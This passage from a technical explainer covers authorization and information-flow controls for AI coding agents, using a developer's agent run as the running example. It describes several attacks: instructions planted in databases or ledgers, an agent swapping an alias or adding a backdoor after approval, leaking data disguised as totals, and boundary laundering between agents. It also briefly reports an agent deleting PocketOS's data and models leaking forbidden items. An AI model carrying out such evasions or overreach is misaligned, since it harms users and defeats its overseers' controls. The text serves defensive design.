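  "ref": "refs/heads/main",
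  "sha": "9c1e...",
  "workflow_ref": "example/repo7/.github/workflows/release.yml@refs/heads/main",
  "workflow_sha": "9c1e..."
}
```

The claims identify the repository, the branch, the revision that triggered the job, the workflow file, and that file's revision. GitHub (2023) added the repository ID and several workflow claims so that a cloud provider could verify a job's source more precisely. The ID is safer than the repository's name, because someone else might later register a name that the company has given up.

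The cloud role should require both the right repository and the right workflow. If it checks only the organization, a job in any of the company's repositories can use it. A condition that names `release.yml` on the main branch excludes Maya's test job and any altered copy of the workflow on her branch.

But these claims don't list all the code the job runs. The release workflow may install a package that has changed since yesterday. If a hostile package can obtain the job's token, the cloud provider will grant access because all the claims are right. A `pull_request_target` job can also run a fork's code while its workflow claim names the default branch.

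### What digests and provenance prove

A *digest* is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file's contents. With a secure method such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly produce a different file with the same digest. Many projects have a lockfile that records the version and digest of each package, so the installer can reject a file that doesn't match.

*Build provenance* is a build service's signed record of how it produced a file. It typically contains the file's digest, the source repository and revision, and the builder's identity. A company that receives the file calculates its digest and compares it with the one in the record. It then verifies the signature and checks that the repository and builder are the ones it expected.

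| Evidence | What it establishes | What it doesn't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Matching digest | The file is identical to the one someone recorded | Who made the file, or whether it was safe when they recorded it |
| Valid signature on the file | Someone with the signing key signed it | Whether the signer examined it or still controls the key |
| Valid provenance | The builder attests that it made this file from this source | Whether the source and its dependencies are safe, or the builder is honest |

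Provenance can expose a file that an attacker built on their own computer and uploaded under a familiar name, but not a backdoor that a maintainer put in the source. A harmful program may even have accurate provenance if the trusted builder used a poisoned cache.

Digests are also useful for model-written code. If Maya approves a database script, the harness can store the script's digest with her approval and calculate it again just before running the script. If the agent has changed even one character, the digests won't match and the approval won't apply. But the digest covers only the approved file, so the script could still download and run code that Maya never saw.

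Signed descriptions of an agent's tools have similar limits. Zhou and Zhang discuss ETDI, a system in which a provider signs each version of a tool's definition, including the permissions the tool needs. They note that the services the tool uses still have to enforce those permissions.

### Less authority, never more

Since good evidence of origin doesn't show that code is safe, it shouldn't give a run extra permissions. A company can express this by adding one more restriction to the overlap *E* of the initiator's, agent's, task's and organization's permissions:

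*R = E ∩ O(c₁) ∩ O(c₂) ∩ … ∩ O(cₙ)*

Here *c₁* to *cₙ* are the pieces of code that have run or are about to, and *O(c)* is the set of permissions the company allows in a run containing code *c*. For thoroughly reviewed code, *O(c)* might include every permission, which leaves *E* unchanged. For a fork, it might include only permission to read public code.

One reason for this rule is that reviewing code doesn't authorize anyone to run it. A colleague's careful review of a script that deletes old customer accounts doesn't mean that Maya may delete accounts, or that she asked the agent to do so today. If the script had its own permission, anyone who could start it could use that permission on targets they chose, much as Tymshare's customer did with the compiler.

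The rule also limits the damage from false evidence. If an attacker forges a package's provenance, the run may keep permissions it should have lost, but it can't exceed *E*. If good provenance could add permissions, the same forgery might give a test run permission to deploy.

Checks on outside code wouldn't have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, because the agent sent that request itself.

Applying the rule too strictly would make agents useless. Almost every test suite runs packages that nobody at the company has read line by line, and a coding agent exists to write new code. The company has to decide which permissions a run can have when it includes unreviewed code. Writing to a working branch may be acceptable if a person reviews every merge and the branch can't start privileged jobs. Deploying to production is much harder to justify, because the code takes effect before anyone can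 examine it.

### Release code that needs more rights than any developer

One objection is that some trusted code legitimately needs more authority than the people who start it. On Unix systems, ordinary users can change their own passwords through a program that writes to the password file, which only an administrator may write to directly. Many companies don't let individual developers deploy to production or use the key that signs official releases, but reviewed release code has to do both. The origin of such code seems to raise its authority.

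A separate *release identity* can hold those permissions instead. As with the contractor's push, the authority comes from the release team, which allows this identity to deploy reviewed revisions of repository 7. When Maya merges a change, a new run starts under the release identity, while her own run still can't deploy. The cloud role checks the new run's repository, branch and workflow before it issues credentials. This check can only prevent the new run from using the team's authority.

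This makes a practical difference even though her merge still leads to a deployment. The release run starts in a clean environment without files from her agent's run, and she can't give it arbitrary commands. Its owner can withdraw its permissions without affecting hers. The password program is similarly limited. It has an administrator's rights, but an ordinary user can ask it to change only one password. An agent with a general-purpose shell isn't limited to such narrow requests, so giving it the release identity would remove most of the protection.

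The company has to control who can edit the release workflow, as with a scheduled job, and require a review before anyone merges to the main branch. Packages are also a risk during the release, because code that runs during the build could misuse the signing key. The company can reduce this risk by building the program in a job without the key and passing the finished file and its digest to a second job, which signs the file but never runs it.

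### Maya's run installs a new package

Maya's second failing test queries the staging database. The agent finds that the test fails on an unusual date format and plans to install a package that handles such dates. The package isn't in the project's lockfile, and nobody on Maya's team has used it.

The harness should reduce the run's permissions *before* installation, because the package may execute a script as soon as the installer unpacks it. The company might use these limits for unfamiliar packages:

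| Permission | Before (*E*) | Allowed with a new package (*O*) | Run from now on (*R*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read repository 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write to the chosen branch | Yes | No | No |
| Read staging | Yes | No | No |

The harness also has to remove the corresponding credentials from the container and restrict its network access to the package registry. If the harness changed only the list, the package could still use a staging password. Uninstalling the package later doesn't restore the permissions, because its script may have edited other files or left a program running.

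The agent can now write the fix and test it with made-up dates, but it can't run the original test against staging. This inconveniences Maya because the made-up dates may not include the format that caused the failure. She can copy a few harmless examples into a test file, or ask a colleague to review the package before the agent uses it with staging.

The run has also lost its permission to push, so the harness can copy the proposed changes out of the container as text and give them to a separate process that never executes them. That process checks that the changes are for Maya's branch and don't touch the workflow files, then pushes them with its own credential. As with `Accept`, a trusted component checks the result and is responsible for using the permission. The check doesn't show that the fix is safe, so any automated job on the branch should run it without secrets, as GitHub does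 for a fork.

Maya then reviews the fix and the new lockfile entry. If the team approves the package, a fresh run can install the version with the recorded digest and test the fix against staging. If the maintainer later publishes another version, its digest won't match, and the harness should again treat it as unfamiliar code.

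## Checking the operation and the target resource

When a run starts, the harness already has a list of its permissions. Some component then has to check what the run does against that list, and the commands an agent types are a poor basis for that check.

In JavaScript projects, for example, `npm test` works much like `make test`. It runs whatever command the project's `package.json` file lists under "test". If the agent or a package edits that file, a rule that permits `npm test` can end up allowing a command that deploys the product.

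Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, traces many published attacks on coding agents to checks that approve a name, such as a path or a command, before a later step connects that name to a different object. Git has the same weakness. A repository can contain settings that make git start other programs, so even a command that only displays information may run code nobody approved. A longer list of permitted commands doesn't help much, since it is still a list of names. In Commey's tests, such a list failed to stop 66 of 74 attacks.

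### One check for the run and one for each effect

A company can instead check at two points. The first is admission, when the harness fixes the run's permissions, files and network access before any unknown code can start. The second is each time the run tries to read or change a protected resource.

Authorizing a run takes both an admission step and a check of each effect. Each effect has to be checked because nobody knows at admission which commit the agent will push or which rows it will query. The admission step is needed because a user's permissions can be broader than the task. If the run tries to push to repository 12, a check of Maya's permissions will pass, since she may write there. Only the limits fixed at admission show that this task concerns repository 7.

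Most of what a run does needs no second check. For example, sorting made-up dates inside the container changes nothing outside it, so the sandbox is enough. The company can let `npm test` run without predicting what it will do, as long as every attempt to access a protected resource is checked first.

Surapani and colleagues make the tool call the basic unit of authorization, so the system checks access at the point of use. This works well for a tool that does one thing, but a single call to a shell tool can start a script that sends hundreds of requests, so the unit for shell commands has to be each individual effect.

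Some designs use the word "admission" differently. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) borrows it from Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, and applies it to every action. Each approved action gets a single-use cryptographic proof.

### Checking a single push

Suppose Maya's agent has fixed the first test and wants to push the result. The check has four steps:

1. **Resolve the target.** The agent's command might name "origin", which is only a nickname for a repository and can point somewhere else after an edit to a settings file. The enforcement point looks up the repository's permanent ID and the branch's full name.
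2. **Build the complete request.** It writes down everything that affects what the push will do.
3. **Authorize that request.** The policy decision point compares it with the run's limits.
4. **Execute the same request.** The enforcement point sends what it wrote down. It doesn't run the agent's original command, which could resolve to a different target the second time.

The complete request might look like this:

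```json
{
  "run": "5512",
  "operation": "update-branch",
  "tenant": "example",
  "resource": {
    "repository_id": "700123",
    "branch": "refs/heads/fix-test"
  },
  "arguments": {
    "old_revision": "4be0...",
    "new_revision": "d17a...",
    "force": false
  },
  "recipient": "git.example.com"
}
```

The tenant is the organization whose part of a shared service the request concerns. The recipient is the data's destination, which here is the git host but could be an email address or a chat channel. The arguments matter because a forced push, unlike an ordinary one, can erase colleagues' commits.

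Silverlock recommends freezing this complete request before authorization, so that nothing can alter it before execution. A DPoP proof doesn't cover the body of the request, so it can't replace this step.

The harness can also fill in some of these fields at admission, so that the agent can't change them. *Security boundaries in agentic architectures* (Ubl and Arora, 2026) recommends this for customer support. An agent helping one customer should get a tool that works only on that customer's data. If the tool accepted a customer number, hostile text could cause the agent to enter a different customer's number. Maya's agent could similarly have a push tool that always uses repository 7 and `fix-test`.

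### When something changes after the check

Security engineers call a change between the check and the action a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. Commey found several in his own system for confining agents. In one, a reviewer approved reading an alias that pointed to a harmless test certificate. The agent could then point the alias at a file of passwords and use the same approval to read it.

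In another example, the agent prepared a typo fix and requested permission to commit it. After the reviewer approved, the agent could add a backdoor to the staged files. The approval would still match because the commit command was the same.

Commey blocked both attacks by tying the approval to the object. For a file, his system records the number the operating system uses to identify it. For a commit, it records the repository's current revision and the staged files. It looks these up again just before acting and refuses if they have changed. When he removed this protection but still required the request's wording to match exactly, both attacks worked again.

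Faster changes need other defenses. A program might swap a folder for an alias after the system checks the path but before it opens the file. Commey's system opens each folder on the path in turn and refuses aliases. It also stops programs from leaving anything running between requests. The swap succeeded in all ten trials with neither defense in place and in none with either one. The defenses don't protect against a change that Maya makes in her own editor at the same moment.

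Remote services can have the same problem. Zhou and Zhang mention a queued message whose recipient's contact details change before it goes out. If the system looks up the name again when sending, the message may go to an address nobody approved, but if it uses the saved address, the message may go to someone who has left the company. It is safer to look up the name again and stop if the new address differs from the saved one.

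Each Git push includes the revision the sender expects the branch to be at, and the server rejects the push if the branch has moved. If a colleague pushes to `fix-test` after the check, the agent has to fetch the new work and request authorization again.

### Five places to check

An enforcement point can only apply rules to what it can observe, and that depends on where it is:

| Enforcement point | What it can check | What it misses |
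|---|---|---|
| Agent harness | The task, the tool and its arguments | What a script does after the shell starts it |
| Tool server | Each call to its tools and the request it sends on | Anything the run does without that server |
| Network exit | Destinations, and the content of traffic it can decrypt | Local changes, and operations hidden by encryption |
| Operating system | Files, processes and connections, including those of subprocesses | What a request means to a remote service |
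| Resource | The exact object, its current state and the operation | The task, unless the credential or request identifies it |

The harness has the most information about the task, but it has to work out which resources a tool call will affect. In the AC4A framework (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), each application supplies a function for this, which takes a call and its arguments and returns the permissions the call needs.

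Suppose an agent requests calendar events from 1 January to 15 February. The calendar's function might return permission to read January and February. A second function subtracts what the agent already has:

*remaining = needed − granted*

If an agent may read only January in a calendar, AC4A blocks a call that also needs February. The same permissions apply when the agent uses the calendar in a browser, where AC4A hides the parts of the page that the agent may not see. A rule attached to one tool wouldn't carry over to the browser.

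Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A with a game and a flight booking. An agent with permission to read June's calendar couldn't read July's or add an event in June. It could search for flights but couldn't book one until the user granted permission for that flight. The demonstrations show that the mechanism works on these examples, but they don't measure how often it would fail in ordinary use.

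AC4A depends heavily on the two functions being correct. If the first reports that a call needs only January when the call also reads February, AC4A will allow it. The paper's safety condition for the second function is also too weak, because it requires only that the function never return a resource outside the original need. A function that always returned nothing would meet this condition and permit everything. The condition should also require the function to return every resource that the agent needs and doesn't have.

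**The tool server** can check its own calls, but many servers run with all the permissions of the user who started them. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) puts each MCP server in a container. A manifest lists the general capabilities the server needs, such as reading files or using the network. The user then approves specific resources, such as one folder or one web address, and the container blocks everything else.

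Bühler and colleagues used language models to write manifests for 296 popular servers and sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers. Those who replied judged 80.9% of the manifests they reviewed correct without changes. The paper's summary reports this as 80.9% accuracy, but the figure doesn't cover the developers who didn't reply or the other 200 servers. The container added 0.6 milliseconds on average.

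AgentBound can keep a documentation tool from reading Maya's signing key, but a git server with access to the git host could still push to the wrong branch. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that AgentBound can't stop attacks that stay within the permitted limits. The container also installs the server's package before restricting the network, so an installation script could contact any address.

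**The network exit** also covers scripts and subprocesses if all their traffic has to pass through it. It can block unapproved destinations, but Silverlock notes that it can enforce rules about operations or recipients only if that information is visible to it. Researchers have paid the network exit little attention. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 39 papers on securing coding agents by their main mechanism, and only one concerns outgoing network traffic.

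**The operating system** can stop a run from bypassing the other checks. Commey's ZTAC system places the agent in a sandbox where it can't open project files, start programs or use the network. The agent can only send requests to an outside broker, which resolves each target, checks it and carries out the operation. The broker runs programs in a second sandbox with rules from the same policy.

Commey compared ZTAC with simpler defenses:

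| Defense | Successful attacks out of 74 |
|---|---|
| None | 74 |
| List of permitted tools and commands | 66 |
| The same list with a sandbox around commands | 56 |
| ZTAC's broker without the sandbox around the agent | 12 |
| Full ZTAC | 2 |

The sandbox around the agent accounts for the difference between the last two rows, because without it the agent could ignore the broker. Full ZTAC also held 14 attacks for a person to review, so its result depends partly on how careful the reviewer is.

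This protection considerably limits what an agent can run. ZTAC completed 43 of 46 individual operations, but only four of seven longer workflows. It doesn't let programs start other programs, which many builds and test suites need to do, and git can't push over the network from inside it. Maya's run would need changes to work there. Speed is less of a concern, because a request that did nothing took about 4 milliseconds.

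Commey wrote both the defense and the attacks and tested them on one small project. The command sandbox in the comparison imitates those in commercial agents, so the figure of 56 doesn't measure any particular product. He found eight flaws in ZTAC while building it, seven of them gaps between a name and an object. Having found that many, he may well have missed others.

### Why the resource should check too

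The git host is the only one of these points that every push to repository 7 has to reach. A script can bypass the harness, and a push through a new MCP server might skip the old server's checks. The host also has the branch's current state, so it doesn't have to predict what a push will change.

A git server can run a program called a pre-receive hook before it accepts a push. The hook receives the full name of each branch in the push and its old and new revisions. If Maya's company runs its own git server, a hook could accept a push from run 5512 only when `fix-test` is the only branch in it. The hook has to check every branch in the push, because one push can update several.

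The earlier checks are still useful because the harness can refuse a bad push sooner and tell the agent why. The harness also has the record of Maya's request, which the host doesn't have unless the credential refers to it. Silverlock wants the harness and the network to fail independently, so that a bug in one doesn't open the other. He points out that they still share a policy, so both should refuse requests when they can't reach that policy.

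Some resources lack fine-grained access controls. An old database might accept one password for everything. The company can then put a proxy in front of the database and block every other route to it, so that the proxy controls access.

### The agent doesn't need the password

A proxy can also hold the credential, as it does for pushes in the web version of Claude Code. A proxy that does this is often called a credential broker.

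Ubl and Arora describe a version in which the proxy adds credentials to traffic for approved domains. Code in the sandbox never receives the credentials, so it can't copy them for later. But they warn that the code can still misuse them through the proxy while it runs. If the proxy adds Maya's full token to any request for the git host, a hostile package can push to all forty repositories. Ubl and Arora work for Vercel, which sells such a proxy, and their warning applies to its product too.

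A broker therefore needs to check the operation as well as the domain. Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, a system that ties a user's approval to a standard description of one operation. A custodian keeps the credentials, verifies the approval and performs only the matching operation.

### How a token can name its target

A resource can do its own checking only if the credential includes the limits. The audience field in Maya's token names the git host. A client can request this with *resource indicators* (RFC 8707) by adding a parameter such as `resource=https://git.example.com` to its request. The authorization server can then issue a token for that service alone, but the audience doesn't limit what the token's holder can do there.

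Scopes do, but each one is a short label, and some services have only broad ones, such as permission to write code. RFC 9396 defines *rich authorization requests*, which replace or supplement these labels with structured descriptions:

```json
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "git_branch",
  "locations": ["https://git.example.com"],
  "identifier": "700123:refs/heads/fix-test",
  "actions": ["read", "update"]
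}]
```

The standard requires a type and suggests common fields for locations, actions and identifiers. Each service defines its own types, and `git_branch` is made up for this example. The authorization server must reject types it doesn't recognize. As with scopes and macaroon caveats, the git host still has to enforce the details.

Zhou and Zhang show how limits can disappear on the way. A user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly. The system then issues a credential that only gives permission to send mail. The mail service can validate that credential perfectly and still deliver the summary to Bob. They express the requirement as

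*α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧*

Here *P* is the approved policy, and *M(P)* is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. *ℰ* gives every effect those controls allow, *α* translates the effects into the policy's terms, and *⟦P⟧* contains the effects the policy permits. The implementation fails because the controls allow sending the summary to Bob, which the policy does not permit. The company can fix this by making the mail service, or a proxy in front of it, check the recipient and content before allowing a message.

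### What MCP authorization leaves out

MCP's authorization rules are based on OAuth. Silverlock, citing the 28 July 2026 revision, explains that they let a server reached over HTTP act as an OAuth-protected service. The June 2025 revision already required clients to use resource indicators and barred servers from passing a client's token to another service.

The specification doesn't define rules for individual tools or their arguments, and Zhou and Zhang describe its scopes as coarse. MCP authorization could therefore establish that Maya's agent may use a git server, but the harness or the server would have to check that a push goes to `fix-test`. The server also has its own credential for the git host. If that credential covers forty repositories and the server doesn't check the target, it becomes a confused deputy.

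A server can ask a client to obtain a broader scope during a session. Silverlock argues that the new scope must stay within the limits set at admission. Otherwise an agent could gain authority simply by attempting something that needs it.

### Three credentials for the same fix

For Maya's push, the choice of credential makes a large difference:

| Attempted push | Token for forty repositories | Token for repository 7 | Credential for one branch |
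|---|---|---|---|
| `fix-test` in repository 7 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Main branch of repository 7 | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Any branch of repository 8 | Allowed | Refused | Refused |

The table assumes that the git host has no other rules. Many teams also protect their main branch, which would block the second push even if the token allowed it, but other branches often lack this protection.

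GitHub's fine-grained tokens can produce the results in the middle column, but those in the last column require a credential that works only through a proxy that checks the branch. The proxy should hold a token for repository 7 rather than Maya's token for all forty, so that an attacker who gets past the branch check can damage only that repository.

Even the narrowest credential lets the agent push bad code to `fix-test`. The agent might have changed the line in `package.json` that defines `npm test`, and the altered command would run with Maya's permissions when she next tests the branch on her laptop. Commey concedes that no access rule can establish whether such an edit is safe, so someone has to read the change before running it.

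## How the class of data limits what the run may do next

A credential for one branch controls where Maya's agent can push, but not what the push contains. Her second failing test queries the staging database. Suppose that database contains copies of real customer records. The agent may read staging and write to `fix-test`, so it could paste a customer's address into a test file and push it. The operation and the target would both be allowed, but everyone with access to repository 7 could then read the address.

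### Four classes of data

To prevent this, a company can sort its data into classes and decide where each class may go. A small scheme might look like this:

| Class | Example | Where it may go |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Published documentation | Anywhere |
| Internal | Source code in repository 7 | Systems open to all staff |
| Customer | Records in staging | Systems and people approved for customer data |
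| Secret | Passwords and signing keys | Only the service that uses them |

The decision point can't determine a record's class, so some component has to attach a label when the data enters the run. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft research system in which tools return results with an extra field for labels. One label can cover a whole result, or each part can have its own. According to *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), people can register labels by hand, or software can infer them from the tool that supplied the data or from existing access lists. For staging, the easiest rule is to label every row as customer data.

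The agent shouldn't choose the labels itself, since hostile text could persuade it that an address is public.

### Permission to read isn't permission to send

Zhou and Zhang point out that access to a document doesn't necessarily include authority to send it. Maya may look up a customer's record to fix a bug, but that doesn't entitle her to email it to a friend.

It can be reasonable to let an agent both read staging data and push code. A push made before the agent reads staging can't contain anything from it, but any later push might. A fixed list of permissions can't distinguish these cases, so the decision to allow a push also has to depend on what the run has already read.

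The company could instead trust the agent to leave out anything sensitive. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this in simulated office work with no attacker. In each of 125 scenarios, an employee asks an agent to gather information and send it to a manager, a subordinate, a peer, someone elsewhere in the organization or an outsider. The agent finds four items that the recipient needs and four that the recipient shouldn't get, such as the employee's walk-away price in a negotiation. A language model simulated the email, chat and calendar tools and judged which items the agent had disclosed.

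The nine models disclosed at least one forbidden item in 15.8% to 50.9% of scenarios. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate but passed on only 53.1% of the information that recipients needed. GPT-5 passed on 93.0% and disclosed a forbidden item in 27.8% of scenarios. That rate nearly doubled when the user listed sources to consult without first checking them for sensitive material. An instruction to withhold sensitive information lowered the rate to 21.3%, but GPT-5 then passed on only 81.0% of the information that recipients needed.

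The exact rates may not apply to a real company, because the scenarios were synthetic, the judge agreed with human labels 83% to 91% of the time, and OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5. But an agent that handles customer records all day would need a far lower rate than any of these.

Most models leaked information to outsiders less often than to colleagues. GPT-5 disclosed something forbidden in 41.7% of scenarios between peers and 16.7% of those with external recipients. The four classes wouldn't prevent many of the leaks between colleagues, because a project deadline and a draft reorganization plan may both be "internal". To prevent those leaks, the label has to specify who may read each item.

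### Data may not move somewhere less protected

*Information-flow control* limits where data, and anything copied or derived from it, may go after a program has read it. The basic rule is that data may not move to a less protected place. For example, internal source code may go into a system approved for customer data, but customer records may not go into an ordinary repository. *SPA* (2026) traces this rule to Bell–LaPadula, a classic model of confidentiality.

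When a program combines data from two classes, the result gets the stricter label. For example, a summary that draws on both a public manual and a customer's complaint is labeled customer data.

Costa and colleagues also use labels that list the permitted readers. If *S(x)* is the set of people who may read *x*, then anything derived from both *x* and *y* has the readers

*S(xy) = S(x) ∩ S(y)*

and the agent may send *x* to a group of recipients *R* only if

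*R ⊆ S(x)*

Suppose Maya, Ben and Chloe may read a bug report, while Maya, Ben and Omar may read the customer's contract. Only Maya and Ben may read a summary of both. If the agent addresses the summary to Ben and Chloe, the system blocks the message.

Labels can also record how trustworthy data is. *SPA* attributes the rule for these labels to Biba, another classic model, in which untrusted data should not influence actions that require trusted inputs. Under a similar rule, model-written code gets no more trust than the text the model had read.

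A language model's answer is hard to label precisely because it's difficult to tell which part of the prompt influenced it. The basic planner in Costa and colleagues' paper therefore gives the answer the strictest label of anything in the conversation. A tool's result gets a label that covers everything the tool may have read. For a shell command, that could be every file in the container and every database the command can reach. After one staging query, even the agent's one-line fix would count as customer data.

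### How CaMeL keeps labels on separate values

CaMeL, a 2025 system for protecting agents from prompt injection, avoids some of this by splitting the agent's work between two models. The *privileged* model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, then writes a short Python program. The *quarantined* model processes untrusted data but can't use tools. If Maya asks for a summary of recent bug reports to go to Ben, the program might be:

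```python
reports = read_bug_reports(limit=3)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarize these", reports)
send_message(recipient="Ben", text=summary)
```

A special interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks the company's policies before every tool call. The privileged model never receives the reports, so a hostile sentence in one of them can't make it add another recipient. The summary inherits the reports' labels, which the interpreter can check against Ben's access. Other values in the program keep their own labels.

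*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in office, banking and travel tasks, with comparable task performance. Later work found a gap in this protection and a larger loss of performance.

Untrusted data can become trusted when one agent delegates to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email a copy to an outside address. The first two agents treated this instruction as data, but the coordinating agent then put the summary into its own instructions to the notification agent, which sent the email. The researchers call this *boundary laundering*. Their remedy,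 multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

They then adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and tested five models with 949 attacks per configuration:

| Protection | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL for each agent separately | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

Results varied widely between models. Without protection, GPT-4.1 followed the planted instructions in 36.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 in none, although Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might succeed against GPT-5.5. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average.

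The researchers ran all these tests without policies about data, so the results show that CaMeL can stop hostile text from choosing an agent's actions, but not that it keeps customer records from the wrong reader. A company has to write policies and label its data to protect those records. Costa and colleagues found that FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it had suitable policies, and that practical attacks remained possible without them.

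CaMeL also doesn't suit debugging well, because its privileged model has to plan without seeing the data, and the next step in fixing a test usually depends on the error message. FIDES lets its planner look at hidden data when necessary, but then sets stricter limits on what the planner can do next.

### The rule of two

Some companies will want a simpler rule that doesn't require tracking individual values. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

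- it processes untrusted input;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate externally.

Parkinson and colleagues took the forbidden combination in their budget scheme from this rule. If a task needs all three properties and can't continue in a new session with an empty context, Meta recommends supervision, such as a person approving the agent's actions.

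An attacker who wants to steal data needs a way to get instructions to the agent, data worth taking, and a way to get it out. Invariant Labs' attack through a public GitHub issue had all three, and removing any one would have prevented the leak. To remove one, an email assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, work without private data, or leave each draft for its user to approve.

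The rule is harder to apply to Maya's agent. A coding agent routinely reads package documentation from strangers and pushes changes, so if the company's source code counts as private data, an ordinary bug fix breaks the rule. Data classes allow a finer distinction. Pushing internal code back to the repository it came from doesn't move it anywhere less protected, but pushing customer records there does. In Meta's own example, a coding agent keeps access to production systems and the ability to change them, and what it reads is filtered according to who wrote it.

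Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data did so without a hostile instruction, so keeping untrusted text away from it would have satisfied the rule without preventing the loss.

### Why the restriction outlasts the access

An agent can safely change which two properties it has during a session, but only in some directions. Meta gives the example of an agent that starts with internet access, then has its communication disabled by a one-way switch before it opens internal systems. Switching back would be unsafe because the model still has the internal data in its context.

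Parkinson and colleagues point out that information stays in an agent's context after the agent loses the authority it used to read it. Maya's agent might lose access to staging at 10:05 and still include a customer's name in a commit message at 10:20. Revoking the database password prevents further reads but doesn't remove rows already in the prompt, a test log or a cached file. Parkinson and colleagues therefore apply their history-based rule to sensitive data as well as untrusted input. They concede that the rule only approximates information-flow control, since it can't follow data that the agent has already passed to an unrelated party.

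### Cloudflare's Trust Ratchet

Silverlock's design for Cloudflare sets a capability ceiling before a task starts, then removes permissions once the agent gets sensitive data. He calls the removal mechanism the *Trust Ratchet* because it can tighten permissions during a task but never loosen them.

His example is a nightly finance job. An agent collects a settlement report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance channel. It may also open a vendor-support case if something looks wrong. The ratchet works as follows:

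1. The agent requests the report. Company policy classifies the report as protected, so the harness holds it back when it arrives.
2. The run enters a restricted state, in which it can no longer contact the processor or vendor support. It can still read the two ledgers and post the summary.
3. The harness stops any work that began under the old permissions, and the network closes the affected connections. Every enforcement point confirms that it has adopted the new state.
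4. The harness gives the report to the agent only after all the confirmations arrive. If one is missing, it keeps the report.

The agent then reads the ledgers. One entry contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, but the harness blocks the attempt. The network also blocks a direct connection to the same destination.

Routes for sending data out need to be closed before the report is released, because an agent can read a table and upload it before a monitoring system reacts. A parallel part of the same task might also already have a connection open.

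The summary needs its own limits because it is the only way left for data to leave the run. In Silverlock's example, it can contain only a status and numerical totals, with no free text. A trusted component checks the result, stores it and gives the agent an identifier. The agent can use this identifier to post the stored result to the finance channel, but can't choose another channel or substitute other text.

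Some information can still leak. Silverlock mentions leaks through a compromised destination on the approved list, a summary format that allows too much, and any route that bypasses the checks. A manipulated agent could also leak data through numbers, for example by disguising an account number as a total, though only the finance channel would receive it. Costa and colleagues' guarantee for FIDES does not cover what an observer can infer from timing or from which tools the agent calls. For instance, if an agent contacts a supplier only when an account is overdrawn, the contact reveals that the account is overdrawn.

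The ratchet also blocks legitimate work. If the agent finds a real problem in the report, it can't open the support case that the task originally allowed. Someone has to authorize a new task to open it.

### Wrong labels and growing restrictions

These limits depend on correct labels. If a colleague copies customer records into a folder labeled "internal", the agent can push them to repository 7 and the system won't detect the mistake. Silverlock handles missing labels by starting the run in a restricted state or refusing to start it. This is the safe default, but it will tempt people to label everything "internal" so that their agents can do their work.

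Correct labels can also make a task impossible to finish. Each document an agent reads can shrink the set of people allowed to see the result, and after enough documents that set may be empty. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) reports that strict flow policies have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

They consider the usual comparison unfair, though, because the unprotected agents in those tests act without asking anyone, while many real products ask a person before each consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted the tasks that agents could finish without any approval. These are the results for the model o3-mini:

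| Agent | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Adds basic labels and asks only when a policy check fails | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

PRUDENTIA, their own system, builds on FIDES and makes the labels and policies visible to the planner, which can then avoid reading data that would restrict it unnecessarily. The argument is convincing for a company that would otherwise require approvals, but a company that already lets its agents act freely would still see them complete less work under flow control.

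### Releasing data on purpose

Some blocked work can continue after *declassification*, an authorized decision to release restricted data or lower its label. The equivalent for untrusted data is *endorsement*, which lets the data influence protected actions.

Maya's agent can fix the test without customer records if it knows which date format causes the failure. Her company could write a small program that reads staging and returns one format from a fixed list, such as "day-month-year". If the data's owner agrees to label that answer internal, the agent can use it and still push the fix, because the records never enter its run. Similarly, FIDES can limit its quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a list, and a policy can treat such answers more leniently than free text.

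However, thirty yes-or-no answers are enough to reveal any nine-digit number, so the company should also limit how many questions a run can ask. Zhou and Zhang describe another danger, in which a workflow asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release. The answer is a single word, but a false "yes" releases the whole draft. Limiting the answer's format doesn't give the source authority to approve the release.

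Kolluri and colleagues left general declassification out of PRUDENTIA because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. Instead, the system asks a person to approve the individual action. It does allow endorsement, so a user can approve an email containing ten tasks once rather than approve ten actions.

Their policies also automatically allow an agent to send data to someone outside the permitted readers if it decided to do so before seeing anything untrusted, on the assumption that the user intended it. This stops an attacker from triggering the release, but it doesn't stop a model from misjudging what to include. The agents in CI-Work disclosed forbidden items without any attacker, and if the company treated its own documents as trusted, this policy would have let those messages through. For customer data, the safer policy is to check the recipients every time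 and leave exceptions to someone entitled to release the data. Maya's permission to read staging doesn't entitle her to make those exceptions.

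## Time windows, approvals and revocation

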